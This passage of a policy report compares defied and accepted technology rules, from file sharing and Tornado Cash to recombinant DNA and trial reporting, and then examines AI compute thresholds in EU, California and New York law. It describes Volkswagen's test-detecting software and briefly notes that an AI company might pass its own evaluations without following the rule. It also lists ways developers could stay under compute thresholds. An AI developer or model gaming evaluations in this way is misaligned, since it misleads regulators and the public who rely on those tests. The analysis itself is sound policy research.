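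The effects then almost disappeared, probably because copyright holders made little use of the law. The Local's *File sharing in Sweden nears record high* reported that sharing had returned to very high levels within the year. Some people may also have learned to hide their identities. In *Compliance or Obscurity?*, Larsson and Svensson (2010) studied how use of online anonymity services changed after the law and treated the change as a consequence of the crackdown.

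Internet providers and much of the public also opposed the law fiercely, according to TorrentFreak (2014). In June 2009 Sweden's Pirate Party, which campaigned to legalise file sharing, won about 7% of the vote in the European elections. Adermon and Liang found that the law's effect faded, but found no reversal. If protest had made copying more acceptable, as Carbonara and colleagues' model allows, sharing in Sweden should have risen above the level predicted from neighbouring countries. The Swedish results fit weak deterrence and evasion better than backlash.

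The French government ran a system of escalating warnings that could end in the suspension of an internet connection. Depoorter and Van Hiel cite research by Danaher and colleagues, who found that awareness of the system raised iTunes sales of songs by 22.5% and of albums by 25%. This too suggests that a credible threat changed behaviour.

Illegal copying later declined in many countries. Quintais and Poort (2019), in *The Decline of Online Piracy*, credit the market more than enforcement, whose effect they consider uncertain. Services such as Spotify and Netflix gave people most of what they wanted cheaply and legally. In Depoorter and Van Hiel's 2014 sample, 88 of 95 students who downloaded illegally also used legal sources. An AI rule could likewise offer supervised access to researchers who want to study a model's parameters.

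### Files for 3D-printed guns

In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas group led by Cody Wilson, posted files for 3D-printing a plastic pistol. People downloaded them more than 100,000 times in two days. The State Department then ordered the group to take the files down, using the same arms-export rules that had once covered encryption. The order restricted only the files, since it was usually legal for Americans to make a gun at home.

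Wilson complied, but other people had already copied the files to sites outside the government's reach. In 2015 he sued with the support of a gun-rights organisation. He argued that the files were speech and that Americans had a right to bear arms, and he said openly that he wanted to make gun control impossible. Loose networks of designers, many of them pseudonymous, didn't wait for the courts and went on to publish designs for better weapons.

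Nobody knows how many people have printed a gun. The US Supreme Court noted in 2025 that police had asked the federal government to trace about 1,600 untraceable home-made guns in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021. But those figures include guns assembled from kits, so they don't measure how much the files contributed. The order clearly failed to remove the files from the internet.

In 2016 an appeals court refused, partly on national security grounds, to suspend the rule while Wilson's case went on. In 2018 the Trump administration settled with him and agreed to let him publish. A group of states sued, and a federal judge blocked the settlement hours before it was due to take effect. Wilson responded by selling the files directly to American customers, which he said the order allowed. After further litigation, regulation of the files passed in 2021 to the Commerce Department, which kept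 a licence requirement for posting ready-to-print gun files online. New Jersey had meanwhile made it a crime to distribute them to most people.

The rule on printable guns survived in a narrower form, while the encryption controls largely disappeared. One likely reason is that many large companies needed encryption but few needed printable guns. Another is that people can picture the harm a gun does.

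### The sanctions on Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash is a set of programs on Ethereum, a public network for digital money. It pools deposits from many people so that observers cannot tell whose money is being withdrawn. In August 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on it, which made it illegal for Americans to use. The Treasury said criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through it since 2019, including money stolen by North Korean hackers. Even the people who wrote the core programs could not alter them or switch them off.

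Someone mocked the ban by using Tornado Cash to send small sums to celebrities, who could not refuse the money and so technically received a forbidden payment. After GitHub, the main site for sharing code, removed the project, Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, put the code back online with EFF's help. The Treasury soon explained that publishing or discussing the code was legal and that only transactions were forbidden. This answered much of the free-speech complaint, and Green would have had less to object to if the Treasury had said it on the first day.

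The main justification was financial privacy. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum, made the point that not all Tornado Cash users were criminals by saying he had used it to donate to Ukraine. Six users took the lawful route, as Bernstein had, and sued the Treasury with funding from Coinbase, a large cryptocurrency exchange.

Use of Tornado Cash dropped sharply after the sanctions but did not stop. Companies such as exchanges obeyed, and many ordinary users stayed away, but the sanctions could not remove the programs, which kept running for anyone willing to take the risk.

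The users won in November 2024, when an appeals court held that programs nobody controls are not property that the Treasury can block. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. The developers still faced criminal prosecution. A Dutch court had already sentenced one of them, Alexey Pertsev, to more than five years in prison for money laundering. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted another, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. The jury could not agree on charges of money laundering and sanctions violations, so prosecutors could try him again on both.

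The Ethereum Foundation pledged $500,000 towards Storm's defence, and many programmers said the case made writing code a crime. Weeks after the verdict, a senior Justice Department official said that writing code without ill intent is not a crime. The operator of an older service, Bitcoin Fog, attracted far less sympathy. He had run a business that handled customers' money, so it was harder to present him as someone punished for publishing software. An appeals court upheld his conviction, as Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports.

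### What the defied rules had in common

In all four cases, resisters could call the forbidden thing speech or knowledge, it was easy to copy, and the harm was remote or disputed. The people whose opinion they valued also admired them as professors, as gifted programmers, or at least as daring ones. Easy copying alone does not produce open defiance. Images of child abuse are as easy to copy as songs, but the people who share them hide, because nearly everyone condemns the harm and no respected group defends the practice.

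The four features apply quite differently to publishing a model's weights (its trained parameters) than to training a very large model.

| Feature | Publishing model weights | Training runs that need large data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Can be called speech or knowledge | Partly. Weights are information, but people cannot read them as they read source code | Hardly. It is an industrial operation, though developers may call it research |
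| Cheap to copy | Yes, but the largest models are expensive to run | No. Every run needs chips, electricity and money |
| Harm is remote or disputed | Yes, for many developers | Yes, since training alone harms nobody directly |
| Resisters have prestige | Yes, especially in open-source software | Partly. Researchers have it, but companies decide |

The free-speech argument is weaker in court for model weights than it was for encryption code. Bernstein's case rested on the fact that programmers use source code to exchange ideas, and nobody writes or reads weights that way. This legal difference may matter little outside court, since thousands of people treated deleting the disc key as censorship even though it was only a number.

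Copying model weights is easy, though harder than copying songs. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills about a terabyte, roughly 200,000 times the size of a typical song file. A determined group could still share it, but few people could run it at home. Smaller models fit on an ordinary computer, so a ban on those would be much more like the ban on copying music. Harm is the part of this comparison most likely to change. If somebody used a downloaded model in an attack that killed people, publishing a similar model could quickly lose its prestige.

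The most important difference for large training runs is that sympathisers cannot repeat one the way they can repost a file, because a run can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The companies that can afford one have premises, bank accounts and shareholders, as did the firms that obeyed the encryption controls while hobbyists ignored them. A rule on training is therefore more likely to meet lobbying, lawsuits or evasion than open defiance. This is an inference from other technologies, and it would be weaker if cheaper methods let small groups train dangerous models.

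A finished model can move from one column of the table to the other in a day, if its developer releases it or a thief copies it. Before that, a regulator deals with one company that has a great deal to lose. Afterwards, the regulator deals with everyone who has a copy, and ordering them to delete it would invite the response that Digg's users gave in 2007.

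## Earlier technology rules that won acceptance, and how far behaviour followed

Some technology rules have won the support of the people they restrict, and these may hold lessons on how to avoid defiance. But people do not always obey rules they approve of, so a drafter has to look at what they did as well as what they said. The cases here involve biologists, medical researchers, drug companies and a carmaker, but no AI developers.

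### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow the result, called recombinant DNA, in bacteria. Some feared that altered bacteria could escape from a laboratory and spread disease. In July 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, led by the biochemist Paul Berg, asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments until an international meeting could discuss the risks. The committee could not punish anyone who refused. Berg later recalled that researchers everywhere observed the pause, although many disliked it.

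The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. *Reconsidering Asilomar* (Russo) describes the participants as an elite group of scientists, policymakers and journalists. They agreed almost unanimously that every experiment should include measures to contain the organisms. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) matched these measures to the estimated risk. The safest work needed little more than lab coats, disinfectant and a ban on eating in the laboratory, while the riskiest needed air locks and showers. A few experiments, such as those with toxin genes, had to be postponed.

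The agreement let most work resume, which must have helped it win acceptance. Its initial standards were stricter than might later prove necessary, and it called for regular reassessment as knowledge grew. A biologist who thought the fears exaggerated could therefore hope to loosen the rules by studying the hazard. Participants also promised to share weakened bacteria that could barely survive outside a laboratory, which made compliance easier.

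In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, issued detailed guidelines and made them a condition of its grants. When Congress considered turning such rules into law the next year, many scientists lobbied against the bills, and none passed. They had accepted rules that scientists wrote and could revise, but they opposed giving legislators control. NIH began to relax the guidelines in 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments no longer needed its advance approval.

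Compliance with the NIH guidelines was good but not perfect. In 1977, during a race to clone the insulin gene, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco used a DNA carrier that NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the material, and the breach became public only when the journal *Science* reported it months later. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at UCLA, used recombinant DNA on two patients abroad without the required approval, and lost federal grants as a result. Neither breach started a movement against the guidelines.

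### Heritable genome editing

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of sperm, eggs or embryos, so that a child's descendants may inherit the change. Scientists at a 2015 summit called it irresponsible to use the technique in a pregnancy until they had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed to its use. Three years later, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genomes of twin girls to make them resistant to HIV (Foong 2025, *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing*).

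He began by evading the rules, keeping the project secret until the girls were born. He came close to defiance when he told the summit where he presented it that he was proud of it. Scientists around the world condemned him, and his university dismissed him. He then served three years in prison for illegal medical practices, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *A New Startup Wants to Edit Human Embryos*. Others might have followed his example if his peers had admired him. He could say that he was helping families with HIV, much as people who broke the encryption controls could say that they were protecting privacy. But his experiment was hard to admire because the risk fell on two children who had no say in it.

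In 2026 scientists still broadly oppose using edited embryos in pregnancies, but some no longer accept a complete ban. In June, Gefen (2026), in *Scientists edited DNA in human embryos*, reported that a Columbia University team had edited embryos for laboratory research, with no intention of using them in a pregnancy. The biologist Knoepfler (2026), in *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries*, called the work exciting but wanted a temporary moratorium on heritable editing. Three scientific and industry bodies had asked for a ten-year moratorium in May 2025 and repeated the call that November, according to ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025). Smith and Hunt (2026), in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, defended waiting at least ten years, arguing that there is little medical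 need and that safety and ethical problems remain.

Others want to reopen the question of whether to ban heritable genome editing. The bioethicists Peter Sykora and Arthur Caplan argue that edits that doctors could later reverse would undermine the traditional case for a ban, according to *Reversible Germline Editing Framework Challenges Traditional Ethical* (2026). South Africa's research ethics council withdrew the section on heritable editing from its guidelines in 2025 after experts and patient advocates raised concerns. Participants in a national dialogue in October 2026 then discussed under what circumstances, if any, the country should allow it, according to Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026).

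Privately funded companies are also testing the norm. Undark (2026) names three start-ups that considered editing embryos for use in pregnancies. One of them, Manhattan Genomics, recruited a prominent fertility doctor and two primate researchers as contributors, so some established scientists no longer reject the idea. But when it approached the gene-editing specialist Fyodor Urnov, he replied, "You will cause zero good and formidable harm", according to Cybertechmag (2025). The company closed after about four months. Preventive, another of the three, started with $30 million, according to WIRED's *Designer Baby Companies Are in Turmoil*, so it has little need of public grants.

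Preventive's founder, Lucas Harrington, told MIT Technology Review (in an article reposted by Cybertechmag) that most scientists he talks to either think embryo editing is inevitable or are enthusiastic but hesitant. He has a commercial reason to believe this. If he is right, the norm depends partly on scientists keeping quiet, and it could weaken quickly once a few respected ones speak up. An anonymous survey would help settle whether he is right. In the United States, Congress has also stopped regulators from considering trials that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

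### Registering clinical trials and reporting their results

Medical researchers have had to follow two similar transparency rules, and they obeyed one much more readily than the other. The first requires them to register each clinical trial in a public database before the first patient enrols. Otherwise a company could run ten trials of a drug and publish only the two that went well. The second requires them to post the results.

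In 2005 a committee of editors from leading medical journals, including *The Lancet* and *JAMA*, began refusing to publish unregistered trials. Laine, Horton and colleagues (2007), in *Update on Trials Registration*, recall that researchers and sponsors feared extra work and a loss of competition. Yet the largest registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, grew from 13,153 trials before the policy to 22,714 a month after it took effect, a rise of 73%. Some of that increase was a one-off, because trials already under way also had to register. But the registry kept growing, to more than 40,000 trials by April 2007. When the editors reviewed the policy after two years, as they had promised, they extended it to early-stage trials.

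Many researchers still registered their clinical trials late. In *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*, Malički, Nachev and colleagues (2025) studied 1,091 trials that finished between 2014 and 2017. Researchers had registered only 64% of them before or during the month the trial began. The share rose from 52% for trials finishing in 2014 to 71% for those finishing in 2017. Late registration defeats much of the purpose, because a researcher who has seen some of the data can change the stated aim to fit. Researchers had learned that they needed to register to get published, but many did not declare their plans in advance.

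In 2007, the US Congress required the sponsors of certain clinical trials (the companies, universities or other bodies responsible for them) to post the results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of completion. A 2016 regulation clarified which trials the law covered and let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, fine sponsors more than $10,000 a day. The table shows how far sponsors complied.

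| Trials examined | Reported within a year | Reported at all |
|---|---|---|
| 13,327 that ended between January 2008 and August 2012 | 13.4% | 38.3% |
| 4,209 due by September 2019 | 40.9% | 63.8% |
| 25,691 due by April 2025 | Unclear | About 78% |
| FDA analysis, 2026 | Not given | 70.4% |

The first row comes from Anderson and colleagues' *Compliance with results reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov* (2015), which probably counted some trials that the law didn't cover. The second comes from DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre's *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020). The 78% comes from Malički and colleagues, who describe it in one place as the share of trials reported within a year and in another as the share reported at all. The latter is more plausible, because the FDA (2026) found no results for 29.6% of the trials that the law very probably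 covers. Reporting has improved since the early years, but the studies' methods differ too much to show whether it is still improving.

Many sponsors seem simply to have neglected reporting, which brought them no benefit. They were not defying the rule, since few objected to the principle of reporting, nor evading it, since anyone could see on the registry that results were missing. DeVito and colleagues estimated that the FDA could have collected more than $4 billion in fines by September 2019, but found no sign that it had collected any. By 2026 the agency had sent 232 preliminary warnings and eight formal notices but still had not issued a fine, according to McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data*. When campaigners petitioned it to start fining sponsors, it refused but agreed to publish its preliminary warnings (Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*).

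After adjusting for other differences, DeVito and colleagues found that companies' odds of reporting on time were about three times those of universities and other non-government sponsors, even though companies may have bad results to hide. Trials sponsored by the US government had the lowest rate of on-time reporting, at 31.4%. Sponsors with many trials did much better than those with few, which suggests that staff and routines matter a great deal. But once a trial was overdue, a company was less likely than other sponsors to report it at all, and some companies may have decided to withhold particular results.

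Even a law that nobody enforces may have some effect. Malički and colleagues point out that sponsors reported results for 77% of the trials covered by US mandates, while researchers posted results for 46% of the trials in their Californian sample, most of which the law did not cover. For German university trials the figure was 8%. The law may have had an expressive effect, making reporting seem normal even for trials outside its scope. Alternatively, American universities may already have hired people to handle the paperwork, or trials covered by the law may differ in other ways.

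Publicity may have helped too. DeVito's team runs a website that names every overdue trial and its sponsor. At 40 leading American universities, reporting rose from 69% to 93% in the two years to May 2021, according to Bruckner (2021). UAEM's *FDAAA 801 Compliance Outreach and Impact Analysis* reports a smaller rise after a more recent campaign. Compliance rose by an average of 2.17% between December 2025 and March 2026 among 39 sponsors that the group had contacted. Neither figure has a comparison group, so some of these sponsors might have improved anyway.

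### Volkswagen's emissions tests

Volkswagen advertised its diesel cars as clean and did not campaign against the American limits on their pollution. From the 2009 model year, however, it installed software that recognised official tests and turned the pollution controls up during them. On the road, the software turned the controls down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide contained such software.

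Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the gap in 2014 by measuring the cars' exhaust on the road. Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year before it confessed to regulators in September 2015. When it pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017, it admitted that some engineers had objected to the software and that a supervisor had told them to carry on and not get caught.

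Volkswagen publicly supported the emissions rule while secretly evading it. Regulators therefore needed a better test more than a stronger norm, and in 2017 the European Union began to require measurements on the road. An AI company that evaluates its own models could be similarly tempted to pass the test without following the rule.

### What differed from the defied rules

| Rule | Who wrote it | Who could withhold something violators needed | Planned review or end date | How peers treated open violators |
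|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Scientists, then NIH | NIH, through its grants | Regular reassessment | Little admiration |
| Heritable genome editing | Scientists and governments | Governments, but public funders have little hold over start-ups | Ten years, as proposed in 2025 | Condemned He Jiankui |
| Trial registration | Journal editors | Journals | Review after two years | Few open violators |
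| Reporting of trial results | Congress | The FDA, which has fined nobody | None | Little notice until campaigners named them |
| Car emissions | Governments | Officials who approve each model for sale | None | Volkswagen hid its violation |
| Encryption, copying, printed guns and Tornado Cash | Governments | Nobody who could reach every user | None | Often admired them |

The best evidence in the table is for the value of a gatekeeper, someone who can withhold what a person needs. Registration and reporting rules applied to many of the same researchers in the same years, and few of them objected to the purpose of either. But journals could refuse to publish researchers who hadn't registered, while the FDA threatened fines for not reporting and never imposed them. The comparison is imperfect because reporting results takes more work than registering and can reveal a failure.

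A gatekeeper can enforce only what it checks. Volkswagen needed official approval to sell its cars, but officials tested them only in the laboratory. Late registration may have persisted for a similar reason, since an editor can see at once whether a trial has a registration number but has to compare dates to learn whether the trial was registered on time. For an AI rule, the gatekeeper could be a cloud company that rents out computing power, a large customer or an insurer. None of these could easily stop a hobbyist from modifying a model on a home computer.

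It probably helped that scientists wrote the first rules on recombinant DNA, but that is not enough by itself. Scientists also wrote the 2015 statement on embryo editing, and He Jiankui edited embryos anyway. Rules that an industry writes for itself may also leave out what outsiders care about. The organisers of the Asilomar conference focused on laboratory safety and largely set aside the wider ethics of genetic engineering and its possible use in weapons.

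A review date may make a restriction easier to bear, but like a sunset clause, it can also encourage opponents to keep fighting. Tying the review to evidence, as the recombinant DNA rules partly did, gives opponents a reason to study the hazard instead of lobbying. Someone drafting an AI rule could therefore state in advance which test results would lead the regulator to relax or tighten the rule.

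The clearest difference between the defied rules and the others is how people regarded violators, but this may be a result of whether they accepted the rule, not a cause. People admire those who break a rule they already dislike, and a regulator can do little to make them disapprove of the violators.

### Why these cases are weak evidence

Writers on technology remember Asilomar because it was dramatic and seemed to work. They remember the encryption dispute because programmers fought the rules, but seldom mention that in the early 1980s some American cryptographers voluntarily sent papers to the National Security Agency for review before publication. Few people write histories of rules that everyone quietly obeyed or ignored. Lessons drawn only from famous cases may therefore exaggerate how often a rule is welcomed or openly resisted.

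The causes also overlap. The biologists of 1974 wrote their own rule, depended on one main funder, expected the pause to end and belonged to a small community whose members knew one another. Any of these could explain their restraint. The table's last three columns can each be reduced to a yes or no, as can whether peers wrote the rule. These four features can combine in 16 ways, but the table covers only nine rules, counting the four in its last row separately, so many different explanations would fit.

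The largest difference between the recombinant DNA pause and AI is the money at stake. Genentech, an early company built on recombinant DNA, was founded in 1976, two years after the pause began. A biologist who waited in 1974 might have lost some months and the credit for a discovery, whereas an AI company that waits could lose customers and investors. The breach in San Francisco happened when several groups were racing for a valuable gene. Embryo editing is now closer to AI in this respect, and support for a ban is under strain as investors arrive. But editing techniques have also improved, which might have weakened that support even without investors.

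A fairer comparison would begin with a complete list of rules, such as every US federal regulation since 1970 that limited the testing or release of a new technology. Researchers would draw a random sample from the list before learning how each rule fared. One team would record who wrote each rule and who could enforce it, using only documents from before it took effect. A second team would measure compliance from inspections and independent tests, because a survey of public statements would have missed Volkswagen's emissions cheating. That team would also need to distinguish defiance from evasion and neglect.

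Regulators could gather better evidence while enforcing their rules. On 30 March 2026 the FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers with missing trial results. If it had delayed a randomly chosen half of the reminders by three months, it could have compared the two groups to learn how well reminders work. An AI regulator could randomly stagger reminders or offers of help to small developers in the same way. There are too few frontier companies for such an experiment, so a regulator would have to follow each one over time and check its conduct independently.

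## Deciding who is covered: compute thresholds

Before drafters decide what an AI rule will require, they must decide whom it covers. The European Union, California and New York all start with a compute threshold, a cutoff based on the amount of computation used to train a model. No experiment has tested how developers react to these thresholds, so the evidence comes from lobbying, public statements and commentary.

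### Which side of the line

Developers measure training compute in floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications. They train a language model on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adjust its parameters as they go. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for developers, gives a rule of thumb for large language models that use all their parameters on every token:

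C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. The six comes from the work done on each token. Making a prediction takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about twice as much again.

Suppose a company trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The compute is

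6 × (1 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴

This is just under the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Training on 18 trillion tokens would take 1.08 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the threshold. The company would need a model ten times as large, trained on about 17 trillion tokens, to pass the American threshold of 10²⁶.

A developer can also estimate its compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. One of the Commission's worked examples uses Nvidia's H100 chip, which has a top speed of 989 trillion operations a second, running at half that speed. At that rate, a hobbyist with one chip would take about 640 years to reach the EU's threshold. A company renting chips at $2 an hour would pay about $11 million to reach it and $110 million to reach the American threshold.

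Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer that generates private training text with another model must include that computation in its total, even for text it throws away. It can leave out safety tests, failed experiments, and the training of a larger "parent" model whose output teaches the new one (distillation). The Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the reported figure, so a company that honestly reports 9 × 10²⁴ may have used 1.17 × 10²⁵ and exceeded the threshold.

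### Whom the three laws cover

The table draws on the law firm Osborne Clarke's (2026) copy of the AI Act, which marks the July 2026 amendments. It also draws on AGORA's copy of *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) as enacted, and on the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the RAISE Act.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
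|---|---|---|---|
| Compute line | Over 10²⁵ | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ |
| Company test | None | Full duties only if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Same as California |
| Can a developer argue that its model should be exempt? | Yes, in exceptional cases | No | No |
| Can officials add a model below the line? | Yes | No | No |
| How the line can change | The Commission can amend it | A state agency recommends changes every year, starting by January 2027 | A state office can recommend changes in yearly reports from 2028 |

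The company in the example would be outside all three lines with 15 trillion tokens and inside only the EU's with 18 trillion.

In the EU, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its provider must test it and report serious incidents. A lower threshold of 10²³ helps identify which models count as general-purpose. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, people who modify someone else's model take on a provider's duties only if they use more than a third of the original training compute. The hobbyist's single chip would need about 190 years to reach that threshold for the model in the example.

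The American revenue tests count a company's affiliates, so a large company cannot fall below the threshold by training its models in a small subsidiary. A smaller company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations still has some duties, such as publishing basic facts about each new model, but New York's fines for breaking the transparency and reporting rules apply only to large developers. This is close to the duty without a penalty that Carbonara and colleagues recommend. New York also exempts accredited colleges in the state when they do academic research.

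### What the line tells developers

A compute threshold can reassure most developers. California's legislators wrote that they wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and a hobbyist can check with one multiplication that the law does not apply to her. The threshold is also a focal point for frontier companies, because each can expect its rivals to have the same duties. The 10²⁶ figure appeared in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, in SB 1047, and then in the two state laws, so American companies planning large training runs have had several years to get used to it.

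Lane and colleagues showed in experiments that people judge an act more harshly once it crosses a legal line, but this finding may not apply to compute thresholds. The lines in the experiments separated legal acts from illegal ones, whereas a company may train a model of any size if it accepts the duties that come with crossing the threshold. Any stigma would have to attach to crossing the threshold and ignoring those duties, and outsiders can seldom tell when a company does this.

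The threshold can also look arbitrary. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, describes the EU's reliance on a single number as a significant departure from the AI Act's original approach, which was based on how people use a system and did not favour any technology. A developer may reasonably object that computation is not harmful in itself, and that a large model for translating poetry could face duties that do not apply to a small model for designing toxins.

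*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the training compute of the leading models has doubled about every six months, or risen tenfold in about 20 months. A threshold set at the frontier therefore soon covers models that are well behind it. In April 2026, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* reported that tens of models would probably pass the EU's threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one, and the July amendments did not change the threshold.

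Better methods let developers reach the same ability with less computation. If the amount needed halved every year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations now would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ in three years, far below the American threshold. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) uses a mathematical model to argue that the advantage of very large models will shrink anyway, because each extra unit of computation adds less ability. If so, a rule that covers only the largest models will eventually miss most of the capable ones.

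These two trends require opposite changes to the threshold, so a regulator has to decide what it is for. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) think that compute is best for identifying the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10²⁶, since the current one covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk. A regulator who wants to cover every model with a certain dangerous ability would have to lower the threshold over time.

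An outdated threshold could do the most damage among open-weight developers. The AI Act exempts free and open-source models from some paperwork, unless they count as a systemic risk. A university group whose model is two generations behind the frontier could face more duties, fewer exemptions and a "systemic risk" label that its peers consider absurd. The label would be easy to mock, and mockery can help a norm against complying to form. This is an inference, and no such group is known to have refused to comply.

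### The fight over SB 1047

California's SB 1047 is the best test so far of how developers react to a compute threshold. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024. In its final form, the bill covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. Their developers would have had to follow a written safety plan, be able to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued them if breaking the rules led to serious harm.

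OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, which would probably have covered them. So did many people it would not have covered, including start-up founders, their investors and academics such as the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. Anthropic asked for amendments, got some of them, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. More than 100 current and former employees of AI companies urged the governor to sign it, including some from companies that opposed it.

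Developers below the compute threshold felt targeted because they built on models from companies above it. If Meta could be liable for what strangers did with its open-weight models, it might stop releasing them. Howell (2024), in *Regulating AI, Hypothetically and in Reality*, compared this liability to making an artist liable for any offence caused by works that other people derived from hers. She thought developers would respond by no longer sharing their models. She objected to the liability itself, and would have done so wherever the threshold was set.

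The bill's supporters tried to address this with amendments in the summer of 2024, which shifted responsibility for a modified model to anyone who spent more than $10 million and used enough computation to modify it. That limited the original developer's exposure, but the opposition continued. Some of the opposition may have been reactance on behalf of others, and some was a practical worry about losing access to free models. Nobody surveyed the opponents in a way that would separate the two.

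Some critics did attack the threshold. One industry letter warned that a compute figure might not capture the risks of future models. Governor Gavin Newsom similarly argued, when he vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a risky setting. His concern that the threshold might miss dangerous models differed from that of open-source developers, who had feared that the bill would reach too far.

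A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same 10²⁶ compute threshold. It replaced the $100 million training cost with the revenue test, so a start-up that spends $150 million on a model but earns $20 million a year avoids the heavier duties. It also dropped the shutdown requirement, the compulsory audits and the special liability for disasters, and relies mainly on publication and reporting. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls SB 1047 a stricter version of SB 53. Anthropic endorsed the new bill. OpenAI asked California to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead, and some trade groups still objected, but the campaign against the bill was much smaller than the one against SB 1047.

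The way the line was drawn explains little of this change. The compute figure stayed the same, and the revenue test helped only the few companies that could afford a huge training run without large sales. The duties changed far more. By then, the largest developers were also publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, and the governor's own experts had recommended more transparency. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), also defended thresholds as a practical compromise between what matters and what officials can measure, which made it easier for him to accept a figure he had criticised.

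An early version of New York's RAISE Act covered models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computation. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She reportedly threatened to veto it or replace it with California's text, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. New York, too, then introduced a revenue test and softened the duties. Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* attributes the changes partly to pressure from the technology industry. Because New York made both changes at once, its case cannot separate their effects either.

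Neither dispute can show how much defiance a compute threshold provokes. SB 1047 never became law, and everyone who fought it did so lawfully. Drafters would learn more from a survey experiment in which each developer reads one of four versions of a bill, with either light or heavy duties and either a compute threshold alone or a compute threshold with a revenue test. Comparing the answers would show whether the revenue test makes a bill seem fairer when the duties stay the same, and whether developers far below the threshold notice the test at all.

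### Staying below a line on purpose

A developer could avoid duties by staying just under a threshold. The company in the example could cut its training text from 18 trillion tokens to 16 trillion, which would lower its compute to 9.6 × 10²⁴ and probably make the model only slightly less capable.

*Beyond Training* (2026) lists four subtler methods that Pistillo and Villalobos identified: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, enlarging a model that is already trained, and using more computation when people run the model. The laws close some of these gaps. California and New York count later fine-tuning, and the EU counts the training behind models that a developer merges. But all three count only training, so a developer can have a smaller model use more computation on each answer without getting closer to the threshold. The final definition in the RAISE Act also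 leaves out models distilled from a frontier model, which an early version covered.

Developers could use these methods to escape a duty, but that does not prove that any have done so. A developer may choose a smaller model because it is cheaper to run. One sign of deliberate avoidance would be a cluster of models just below a threshold and a gap just above it. Such a cluster would be hard to find, because many companies keep their compute figures secret and regulators rely on what developers report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no independent technical system for checking those reports in any of the three jurisdictions it compared.

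Erben and colleagues suggest asking developers to estimate compute from both hardware and parameters, and investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. Protected channels for whistleblowers would also help. Erben and colleagues warn that very intrusive checks could seem heavy-handed. A regulator trying to catch a developer that quietly evades the rule could then turn its honest competitors against the rule.

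A regulator should also ask how the developer stayed below the threshold. If a company trains a weaker model to avoid the rule, the public may be safer, and the rule has partly worked. But if it uses methods the threshold doesn't count to build a model as capable as one the rule would cover, it has evaded the rule and the danger remains.

### Choosing between tests

The table compares five ways of deciding who is covered. No study has compared these designs among developers, so the judgements are inferences from the laws and from the research on fairness and certainty described earlier.

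| Test | Perceived fairness | Evasion | Defiance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed compute figure | Clear, but looks more arbitrary each year | Easy to plan for | Low at first, higher once the line catches ordinary models |
| Presumption that a developer can rebut | Better, if officials really listen | Harder if officials can also add models below the line | Lower, unless refusals look automatic |
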